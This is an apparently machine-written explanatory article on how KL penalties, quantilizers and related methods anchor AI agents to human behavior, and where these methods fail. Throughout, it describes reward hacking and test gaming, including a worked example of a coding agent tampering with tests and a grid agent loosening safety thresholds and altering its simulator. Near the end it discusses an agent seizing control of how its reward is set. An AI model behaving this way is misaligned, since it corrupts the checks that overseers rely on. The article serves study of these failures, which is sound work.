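# Commercial Pressure to Loosen the Anchoring of AI Agents to Human Behavior

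## What it means to keep an agent close to human behavior

An AI agent is a program that takes actions to carry out a task, such as editing code, playing a game, steering a car or placing orders on an exchange. Developers train agents to imitate recorded examples of people doing the task, to achieve a high score for the results, or both. Anchoring is any training method that keeps an agent's behavior close to those human examples, or to a model learned from them, even when different behavior would score higher.

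An agent that behaves much as people do will seldom rewrite a failing test to make a broken program appear to work, because people seldom do that. But staying close to human behavior also makes it hard for the agent to do better than people, and many customers would pay for better-than-human results. This gives developers a reason to loosen the anchor. The question is how far commercial pressure explains the loosening in games, code, robotics and trading, and what protection is lost as a result.

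### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and gets a numerical reward for each attempt, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that received a higher reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, uses the example of a thermostat. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy starts by switching the heater at random and, after many trials, learns to heat the room when it is cold. For a language model, the action is usually a whole response to a prompt. The reward comes either from a learned model of what people prefer or from a check such as a unit test, in which case it is called a verifiable reward. Both are proxy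 rewards, which are measurable scores that stand in for what the developer wants.

Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person doing the task, without using a reward. Its simplest form, behavioral cloning, raises the probability of the action that the person took in each recorded situation. Developers can then freeze a copy of the resulting policy, called the reference policy, and measure how far later versions move from it.

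### Four ways to anchor

The tightest anchor is to train an agent only to imitate people. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained an agent to play the video game Minecraft by behavioral cloning on about 70,000 hours of online video. This training doesn't reward the agent for departing from what players do, but it also doesn't guarantee that the agent will play as well as they do. The agent made on average 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, while players hired by the researchers made 5.44.

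Developers can also start from imitation and then train freely on reward. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, observed that in earlier translation and dialogue systems built this way, reinforcement learning overwrote the policy learned from data. It is debatable whether this approach counts as anchoring. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture that accompanies the textbook, cites evidence that among the policies that solve a task, reinforcement learning on an agent's own attempts tends to settle on one near the starting policy. But the objective contains no term that would keep the agent there if a higher score lay further away.

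Jaques and colleagues kept a fixed copy of a network trained on data and penalized a second network for departing from it, while rewarding the second network for melodies that followed the rules of music theory, or for molecules with drug-like properties. This is called the KL penalty because it measures the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended it to language models with a reward learned from human judgments, and it became the standard anchor in that field.

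The remaining method adds an imitation loss to the reward objective, so that every update optimizes for both. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), a simulated robot hand learns first by behavioral cloning and then by reinforcement learning, with an added term that favors the demonstrators' actions in the situations they met. The researchers let this anchor fade as the policy reaches the demonstrators' level, because from then on it would bias the agent. The follow-up, *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), reports that in simulation the method outperformed the demonstrations while keeping their style.

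An imitation loss can also raise performance. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), a robot learned to stack blocks. Without the imitation loss, it learned to stack three blocks about half as fast and never succeeded at longer tasks. It stopped early to keep the reward it had, because adding another block might topple the tower. Language-model developers have used the same technique. Lambert recounts that the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, added a term for predicting ordinary text because reward training had made the model worse at standard language tasks.

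### What the KL penalty does to the probabilities

For an agent with policy π and reference policy π_ref, the KL divergence is

```
KL(π, π_ref) = sum over actions a of  π(a) · ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) )
```

Developers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the agent and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the agent and the reference policy give them. The result is in nats because the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and rises steeply when the agent often does something that the reference almost never does.

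The penalized objective is the average reward minus β times this divergence:

```
maximize   average r(a)  −  β · KL(π, π_ref)
```

The number β sets how much each unit of distance reduces the reward, so a smaller β means a looser anchor. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty: it keeps the agent's output varied, it keeps the agent in the range where the learned reward is still valid, and in their story-continuation tasks it kept the text coherent while the human raters judged only style.

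The objective has an exact solution:

```
π_new(a) = π_ref(a) · exp( r(a)/β ) / Z
```

The formula multiplies each action's reference probability by the exponential of its reward over β, then divides by Z, the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving it for ln π_ref and substituting the result into the objective gives β ln Z − β · KL(π, π_new). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π_new, so π_new is the best policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence that updates it. The formula is older than language models. Physicists know the form as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived versions of it in 2005 and 2007,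 according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains that the formula holds for both learned preference rewards and verifiable rewards, since only the source of r differs.

Suppose a coding agent must repair a program, and its reward is the score from an automatic check. The reference policy makes an ordinary fix with probability 0.90, for a reward of 0.5, and a clever fix with probability 0.099, for a reward of 0.8. With probability 0.001 it tampers with the tests so that everything passes, for a reward of 1.0. At β = 0.1, the three exponentials in the formula are about 148, 2,981 and 22,026. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 133.6, 295.1 and 22.0, which add up to 450.7. The probability of tampering is therefore 22.0/450.7, or 4.9%. The column for true value assumes that tampering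 is worth nothing to the developer and that the ordinary and clever fixes are worth their reward.

| Policy | Ordinary fix | Clever fix | Tampering | Average reward | True value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 86.9% | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.005 |
| β = 0.1 | 29.6% | 65.5% | 4.9% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 1.1 |
| β = 0.02 | under 0.001% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 1.00 | 0.004 | 6.9 |

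At β = 1 the agent stays close to human behavior and barely improves. At β = 0.1 the developer gets the improvement that loosening is meant to produce, with the clever fix going from one attempt in ten to two in three. Tampering also becomes 49 times as common, but a developer who looks only at average results would be pleased. Below about β = 0.044 tampering is the most likely action, and by β = 0.02 the measured reward is nearly perfect while the true value has collapsed. This is over-optimization, the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true result gets worse. With no penalty, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward output, which here means tampering every time.

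The formula never raises a probability from exactly zero, so an action that the reference rules out stays out. This rarely helps with language models, which usually give every token (a word or piece of a word) some probability, though the probability of a long sequence can be astronomically small, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar result for training on checks that sometimes err. In its mathematical model, any β above zero prevents total collapse onto bad outputs, but the share of bad outputs can get arbitrarily close to 100% as β shrinks. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a faulty reward proxy can do but doesn't correct the proxy.

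Published values of β are hard to compare without knowing the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03 on their two summarization tasks, after scaling the learned reward to a variance of 1. For the story continuations, they adjusted β automatically to reach a target divergence, 6 nats for one style and 10 for the other. Divergence is easier to interpret. Turning a one-in-a-thousand action into a certainty produces a divergence of ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats, which is below the larger target. Ziegler and colleagues also compared their trained policies with an estimate of the exact solution and found a sizable gap in reward at the same divergence, which more training largely closed. A real run may therefore stop well short of the solution the formula gives.

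The KL penalty averages over what the agent does. An imitation loss measures closeness in the opposite direction, averaging over what the demonstrators did, so it mainly punishes the agent for leaving out things that people do. If the coding agent tampers half the time and otherwise keeps the reference proportions, the KL penalty is 2.8 nats, but the same comparison averaged over the reference's actions is only 0.7 nats. At equal weight, an imitation loss therefore does less to discourage acts that people rarely commit.

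### Why a trust region does not anchor an agent to people

Many training algorithms include a limit that looks like a KL penalty but has a different purpose. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) requires each update to keep the KL divergence between the old and new policies below a fixed bound, which defines a trust region. This prevents a single update from badly damaging the policy, but it keeps the agent close only to its own recent version.

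Small policy updates can add up to a large change. In the coding example, a trust region of 0.01 nats per update would let tampering rise from 0.1% to 99.6% in about twenty updates, none of which would exceed the limit. The final policy would be almost 7 nats from the reference.

Language-model training often combines a cap on step size inside the algorithm with a penalty on distance from the starting policy, and Lambert treats these as separate limits. Developers often take only one gradient step per batch of samples, in which case the cap has no effect and only the penalty limits how far the model moves. According to Lambert's lecture, developers of agents in 2026 tend to drop the penalty and focus instead on trust regions around the policy that generates the training samples.

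Resetting the reference model changes what a KL penalty measures. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for shorter reasoning and added a KL penalty to keep it from collapsing into stopping early. They replaced the reference with the current policy at regular intervals, which made the penalty work "like a trust region". After the first reset, the penalty no longer measured distance from the original model. To interpret a developer's statement that it trained with a KL penalty, readers therefore need to know what the reference was and whether it changed.

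### What the reference is made of

Even a fixed reference is rarely an unaltered model of human behavior. For the story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2, a model of web text, and trained it further on a collection of books. They then sharpened its probabilities, making likely words even likelier, to get better samples.

Models of human action can be further removed from what people did. Online Minecraft videos show the screen but not which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues hired players, recorded 1,962 hours of their keypresses and mouse movements, and trained a model to infer the actions from the video. It got 90.6% of keypresses right on hired players' games that it had not seen in training. They then used it to label 70,000 hours of online video, and trained an agent to imitate the inferred actions as if they were recorded human ones.

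Current language models may be anchored to the behavior of another model. According to Lambert, one of the two usual ways to build a reasoning model is to train it on the outputs of a model that has already been through extensive reinforcement learning. OpenThoughts, a public dataset from 2025, contains 1.2 million such examples from a single model. A developer may also use an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint as the reference. In both cases, the agent stays close to whatever the earlier training produced, including habits that few people have.

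Such habits matter as much as β does. Suppose the coding agent's reference had learned tampering from machine-written examples and did it 5% of the time instead of 0.1%, with correspondingly fewer ordinary fixes. At β = 0.1, the agent would then tamper in 72% of its attempts, compared with 4.9% under the original reference.

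## What closeness to a reference policy guarantees

The safety argument for anchoring is that if the reference policy almost never does a particular harmful thing, and the agent stays close to the reference, the agent should almost never do it either. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) express this principle in the title of their paper, *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, though they criticize how developers apply it. The principle is attractive because nobody has to foresee the harm. A developer who never considered that an agent might delete a customer's backups still gets some protection, because the people in the training data seldom deleted backups.

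Closeness to a reference policy protects best against harms that people rarely commit, but gives little protection against sloppy code or overconfident advice, which people produce all the time. In an unfamiliar situation, a model of people can also give some probability to acts that no demonstrator would commit. Even with a perfect reference, the guarantee depends on how close the policy is and how rare the harm is, so both need numbers. For the same policy, the guarantee can be that a one-in-a-million harm becomes at most 100 times as common, or at most 380,000 times as common, depending on which measure of closeness the developer limits.

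### Limiting how much any probability can rise

The simplest guarantee comes from the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent with the task of winning money on the stock market. It might crash the market, because nothing in its objective counts against a crash. Instead of taking the highest-scoring action, a quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by proxy reward, keeps the best fraction q, and samples from that fraction in the reference's own proportions:

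```
π_q(a) = π_ref(a) / q     for actions in the best fraction q
π_q(a) = 0                for all other actions
```

(An action on the boundary keeps only part of its share.) No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, it follows that

```
sum over a of π_q(a) · c(a)   ≤   (1/q) · sum over a of π_ref(a) · c(a)
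```

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy, however wrong the proxy is. If the reference causes a harm once in a million tasks, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in ten thousand. The rate gets that high only if the proxy ranks every harmful action in the best 1%, which can happen when the proxy rewards the harm.

Developers can get a similar guarantee from best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The chosen response can be harmful only if at least one of the n samples is, so it is at most n times as likely to be harmful as a single sample from the reference.

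Taylor also proved that a developer who knows only that the reference rarely causes the harm cannot get a better guarantee. If all the harm comes from one action, any policy that multiplies that action's probability by more than 1/q exceeds the quantilizer's bound.

MIRI acknowledges that the method depends on a good reference and has trouble with repeated decisions. Suppose a harm takes five steps, and the reference takes each step one time in a thousand. The reference completes the sequence once in 10^15 attempts. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 separately at each step could take each one 10% of the time and complete the sequence once in 100,000 attempts, which is ten billion times as often. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps limits the increase to a factor of 100, but the developer must then be able to generate and score whole plans.

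### What a KL budget allows

Limiting the KL divergence, the usual way to anchor a language model, gives a weaker guarantee. The divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability and the reference's, so it can stay low even when one ratio is enormous.

Suppose a harmful event has probability p under the reference and x under the agent, and the KL divergence is at most D nats. Sorting all outcomes into two groups, harm and no harm, can only reduce the divergence, so

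```
D  ≥  x · ln(x/p)  +  (1 − x) · ln( (1 − x)/(1 − p) )
   ≥  x · ln(1/p)  −  ln 2
```

The second line holds because x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) is never below −ln 2, and the part left out, −(1 − x) ln(1 − p), is never negative. Rearranging gives

```
x  ≤  (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p)
```

For a one-in-a-million event, ln(1/p) is 13.8. The last column below solves the first line of the derivation exactly.

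| KL budget D (nats) | Limit from the simple formula | Exact maximum probability of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.1% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 12% | 9.5% |
| 4.6 | 38% | 38% |
| 10 | 77% | 76% |
| 13.8 or more | no limit | 100% |

If the reference policy causes a harm once in a million tasks, a budget of 13.8 nats allows an agent to cause it every time. Making the harm rarer in the reference policy helps less than one might expect, because its probability p enters only through its logarithm. If the reference policy caused the harm once in a billion tasks, a budget of 10 nats would still allow the agent to cause it in 52% of tasks, down from 77%.

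A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes each action it might take 100 times as likely as under the reference policy, so its KL divergence from that policy is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If the reference policy causes harm with probability 0.0001%, the limit of 100 on the ratio keeps the quantilizer's probability of harm at or below 0.01%. A limit of 4.6 nats on the divergence alone would allow a probability of 38%.

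*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends an intermediate measure, the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. It averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, then subtracts 1, so a few very large ratios raise it much more than they raise KL. For the same quantilizer it is 99, which limits the probability of the one-in-a-million harm to about 1%. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event, is a worse measure than KL. Cohen and colleagues point out that a limit on it would fail even with a perfect model of a trusted person. With a limit of 0.1, in one task out of ten an agent could do something the person would never do.

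### Small divergences add up over an episode

The D in these formulas is the KL budget for a whole episode, whereas training software often reports an average per token. Cohen and colleagues note that the divergence over an agent's whole lifetime is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. An agent that averages 0.002 nats per token over 10,000 tokens therefore reaches 20 nats, well above the 13.8 nats at which a one-in-a-million harm can become certain. It passes that threshold after about 6,900 tokens.

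The average also doesn't show where the agent diverges from the reference. A command that deletes a database might take ten tokens. An agent could match the reference exactly on the other 9,990 tokens and diverge by all 20 nats on those ten, and the average would still be 0.002. The same 20 nats could also come from a slightly different writing style that does no harm. A large total removes the guarantee, but it isn't evidence that anything has gone wrong.

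Longer tasks make a fixed guarantee harder to keep. Holding total divergence from the reference policy to 1 nat requires an average of at most 0.0001 nats per token over 10,000 tokens, and 0.000001 over a million. A developer who keeps the per-token figure constant while giving an agent longer tasks therefore loosens the anchor, even though no training setting has changed.

### Over-optimization curves

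These limits describe the worst policy within a budget, but the policy that training finds depends on the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this dependence at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the source of truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

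The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b as fitted constants, the gold score followed

```
best-of-n sampling:       gold gain = d · (a − b · d)
reinforcement learning:   gold gain = d · (a − b · ln d)
```

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. If these curves hold, a developer who goes moderately past the peak loses some of the gain but still has a better model than the initial one. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula on samples of up to 1,000 responses (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

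Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimize sooner, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

At any given KL distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. The finding is compatible with the KL bound, since stopping early also keeps the agent closer to the initial policy. But it suggests that the penalty limits how far an agent moves from that policy without steering it toward better behavior. Reinforcement learning also moved much further in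 KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula for over-optimization also fits methods that train a model directly on preference comparisons, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent over-optimization.

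Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how far a given amount of preference data lets a developer go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a model in which the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If m is roughly the number of comparisons that bear on a given prompt, then

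```
true gain  ≤  σ · √( 2 · min( D, ln(1 + 2m) ) )
```

Raising the budget D above ln(1 + 2m) cannot increase the true reward any further, and it gives the agent more room to exploit the proxy. Because this limit grows logarithmically, justifying a looser anchor takes a lot of data. A thousand times as many comparisons support only about 6.9 more nats, and the 20 nats in the 10,000-token example would take about 240 million relevant comparisons.

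The researchers tested the predicted effect of the amount of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They tested best-of-n sampling and an idealized version of KL-penalized training, but left tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

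In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) offer a theoretical reason why an intermediate distance should be best. They study agents that maximize a fixed objective defined on outcomes. One example is a coding agent for a power grid, with a proxy reward that counts outages and simulation tests passed. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. Under their assumptions, a designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information to make such an objective safe for a very capable agent. But they also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that, under a mild condition, some proxy carrying very little information, combined with a strong enough KL penalty, does better than a baseline policy that knows nothing about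 its environment.

The proof shows that a suitable penalty exists, but it doesn't include a method for finding it. The argument for catastrophe also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or one cluster of similar outcomes, is no help in predicting the value of others. People generalize better than that about what they want, and a learned reward model may too.

Another response is to try to keep the proxy accurate instead of keeping the policy close to a reference. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward hacks often sit on sharp peaks, where small changes to the model cause large changes in reward. Penalizing large gradients during training worked better than a KL penalty on several language-model tasks. Their theory does not rule out a broad region where the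 proxy is consistently wrong. Because the method does not limit distance from a reference, it also does not bound how common a rare harm can become.

### When reward errors can be enormous

A KL penalty that keeps an agent close to the reference policy does not always stop it from gaining much from errors in the proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on how large the errors can be. In the paper, the proxy reward is the true value plus an error. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, then some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

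Suppose the reference produces an error larger than t with probability 1/t³. An error above one million then occurs once in 10^18 tasks. An agent that produces such an error once in 10,000 tasks raises its average reward by at least 100, with a KL divergence from the reference of only about 0.003 nats. If it instead produces errors above a billion once in ten million tasks, it gets the same increase with a divergence of about 0.000005 nats. The true value hardly changes, because almost every task goes as before. A developer who watched the reward and the KL divergence would see a large increase in reward and almost no departure from the reference.

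The KL bound on rare events still holds in this example, since the agent does the strange thing very rarely. But the KL divergence doesn't limit the average when single events can be extreme. Likewise, if the reference's losses are heavy-tailed, an agent can have a tiny KL divergence and a very large expected loss. A quantilizer avoids this because its expected loss is at most 1/q times the reference's, whatever the shape of the tail.

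Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly did not find them. Rewards for text from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an extreme reward. The best they found was so improbable that producing it in 1% of responses would require a divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy, and it would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They could not search every possible text, so this makes the failure unlikely for those models but doesn't rule it out.

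Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless observed over-optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because the errors were not independent of the true value. Responses that exploit the proxy may tend to be worse.

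A capped reward rules out enormous reward errors. A coding agent whose unit tests return 0 or 1 cannot receive a reward of a million because of one error, although it can still learn to tamper with the tests. Capping works less well where extreme results matter to the developer. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose financial returns are heavy-tailed. If its reward is capped, the agent has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

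### When small changes in action lead to different situations

An agent that acts over many steps can stay close to the reference policy in each action and still end up in states the reference policy rarely reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated insulin pump. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin. The trained agent gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

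For example, suppose the reference's doses vary independently around an average, and the agent lowers every dose by a tenth of a standard deviation. Each dose then adds 0.005 nats of divergence from the reference. After 1,000 doses, the total dose is 100 single-dose standard deviations lower, while the reference's own total typically varies by only about 32. The divergence has reached 5 nats, but an average of 0.005 per step looks negligible.

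Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. For any penalty on the average difference between action probabilities, they construct an environment in which a policy scores better than the reference on the penalized objective but worse on the true reward. The penalty fails because averaging over steps makes a slow drift look small. A KL budget for the whole episode would still limit rare events in such an environment, because it also covers the situations the agent reaches.

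Their alternative is to limit how far the agent's occupancy measure moves. The occupancy measure is the share of time that a policy spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward in the situations the reference visits, and the agent visits no combination that the reference never does, then

```
true gain  ≥  (1/r) · [ proxy gain  −  √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]
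```

Both gains are in standard deviations under the reference, and χ² is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, any proxy gain above 0.6 guarantees some true improvement. The largest proxy gain possible at that divergence is 1, which guarantees a true gain of 0.5. However, the formula requires an estimate of r, which a developer can get only by measuring the true reward on at least a sample of the reference's behavior.

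The researchers compared these penalties in simulations where they knew the true reward. The table shows the median true reward in three of those simulations. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Training | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin pump (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
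| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the agents did far worse than the reference. In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps to keep the highway clear. The KL penalty on actions prevented these failures in every simulation, but in the pandemic and insulin simulations it left almost no improvement over the reference. The penalty on situations and actions recovered most of the possible gain in the insulin simulation but little of it in the pandemic simulation. Each result uses the penalty strength that gave the best outcome. A developer without access to the true reward would find that strength harder to choose.

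Penalizing occupancy is also harder. Developers can compute action probabilities directly, but to compare occupancy measures they have to train a second network to distinguish the agent's situations from the reference's, and rely on its estimates. This extra work is unnecessary for a language model that writes a single response. Its situation is the prompt and the text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce, so the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the divergence between actions. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to change as developers train language models to use tools and hold long conversations. For example, a coding agent can bring down a server through many sequences of commands, each of which a human engineer might have typed.

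## Why the guarantee weakens in new situations

Quantilizers and KL budgets limit how far an agent moves from its reference policy. But that policy only predicts what people would do, and preventing inhuman behavior requires the agent to stay close to what they would actually do. In familiar situations, the prediction is often accurate enough that the difference hardly matters. In a situation that no demonstrator encountered, a careful predictor cannot rule out some actions that people would never take, and reward training can find and amplify those actions. Cohen and colleagues support this argument with a theorem and an experiment, and propose a remedy.

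### Close to the model, far from the person

Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. If a shop is within a mile of the station and the station is within a mile of the school, the shop is within two miles of the school. KL divergence gives no such bound, and Cohen and colleagues show why with the example of a coin. Suppose a trusted person always plays tails. A model of that person gives heads a probability of 0.5%, and an agent copies the model exactly.

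| Comparison | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Agent from model | 0 |
| Person from model | 0.005 |
| Agent from person | infinite |

The last divergence is infinite because the agent sometimes plays heads and the person never does. It stays infinite as long as the model's probability of heads is above zero, however small.

Developers can measure and reduce only the first two divergences. Training a model to predict demonstrations reduces the person's divergence from the model, but like any imitation loss, it barely penalizes the model for giving a small probability to something people never do. Reward training can then increase that probability. If the model gives heads a probability of 1 in 200 and heads earns a higher reward, a limit of 5.3 nats (ln 200) on the agent's divergence from the model still allows the agent to play heads every time.

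More data shrinks the remainder, but the protection grows slowly. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives heads a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n tails and no heads. The 0.5% in the example corresponds to 198 observations. A million observations would reduce the probability to about one in a million, and the agent would then need 13.8 nats to play heads every time. About 5,000 times as much data adds only 8.5 nats of protection, and all of it must come from the same situation.

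### The theorem on unprecedented events

Real predictors generalize from earlier situations rather than starting from nothing in each new one. Cohen and colleagues therefore analyze an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction, which generalizes about as well as theory allows. It considers every computer program that could be producing the person's actions. A program that is n bits long starts with a weight of 2^-n, so shorter programs count for more. Programs lose weight when they predict badly. No computer can run this procedure exactly, but Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that neural networks generalize well because they approximate its preference for short programs. If that is right, the theorem may be relevant to real models.

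The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before, such as the first time an agent's next action would send an email to the White House. Once E happens, some policy earns almost the highest possible reward while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the predictor for the rest of the agent's life. That limit doesn't depend on how long the agent runs or how safely the demonstrators behaved.

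The proof takes any program p that might describe the person and builds a slightly longer one:

```
if E has never happened:   act as program p does
otherwise:                 act to maximize the reward
```

The extra instructions take Δ bits. They have to describe E, the reward function and a target level of reward, and they include a constant amount of code for the search. The longer program therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of p. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weights. When E happens for the first time, the longer programs together still hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight. It follows that

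```
KL(reward maximizer, predictor)  ≤  Δ · ln 2
```

(The published theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit.)

The predictor can't rule out that people will start maximizing the agent's reward the first time E happens, because nothing they did before E could be evidence against it. Switching to that behavior uses part of the KL budget once, and continuing it uses almost none. An agent could also copy the reference policy until E happens, which would leave its whole budget for the switch.

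Near-maximal reward is dangerous only if the reward is flawed. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could permanently secure the maximum reward by taking control of how people set its reward. They assume that only unsafe strategies of this kind reach near-maximal reward, and that the agent can find them.

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues describe the constant part as small, roughly the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. But even 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of code, would give a limit of 693 nats, so the theorem would be no reason to distrust a lifetime budget of 20 nats. An agent that averaged 0.002 nats per token would pass 693 nats after about 350,000 tokens. The theorem is therefore more worrying for agents that run for a long time under a per-token penalty than for a chatbot that writes one response.

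### Why more training data helps so slowly

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the limit. More data helps only because it includes more of the simple events, so the simplest event that hasn't happened yet takes longer to describe and Δ grows. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing that happened to an adult last month with the simplest new thing that happened in the second month of that person's life. The adult's takes more words to describe, but not many more, given how much experience separates the two.

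The complexity of the simplest event still to come provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the elapsed time, and even than the logarithm of that logarithm. The proof uses the event that the step count reaches some number T. Most large values of T take about log₂ T bits to describe, but a few enormous ones, such as 10^(10^10), have very short descriptions. However long an agent has run, its step count has yet to reach some number of this sort.

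That number may be so large that no deployment will ever reach it, so the proof is weak evidence about how often real agents meet simple new events. Self-driving cars are better evidence. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of these cars have enormous datasets and still keep encountering road conditions without precedent.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. The unmodified base model wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward.

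The researchers could not get the usual fixed penalty per token to work. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They instead designed a network that keeps the agent within a total KL budget, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats per 256-token episode.

The agents learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Because the agent received a reward for every student reply, short turns let it collect more rewards before the episode ended. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing between turns, which made room for more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small to guarantee silence, but the agent used almost all of it trying to stay silent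 and partly succeeded.

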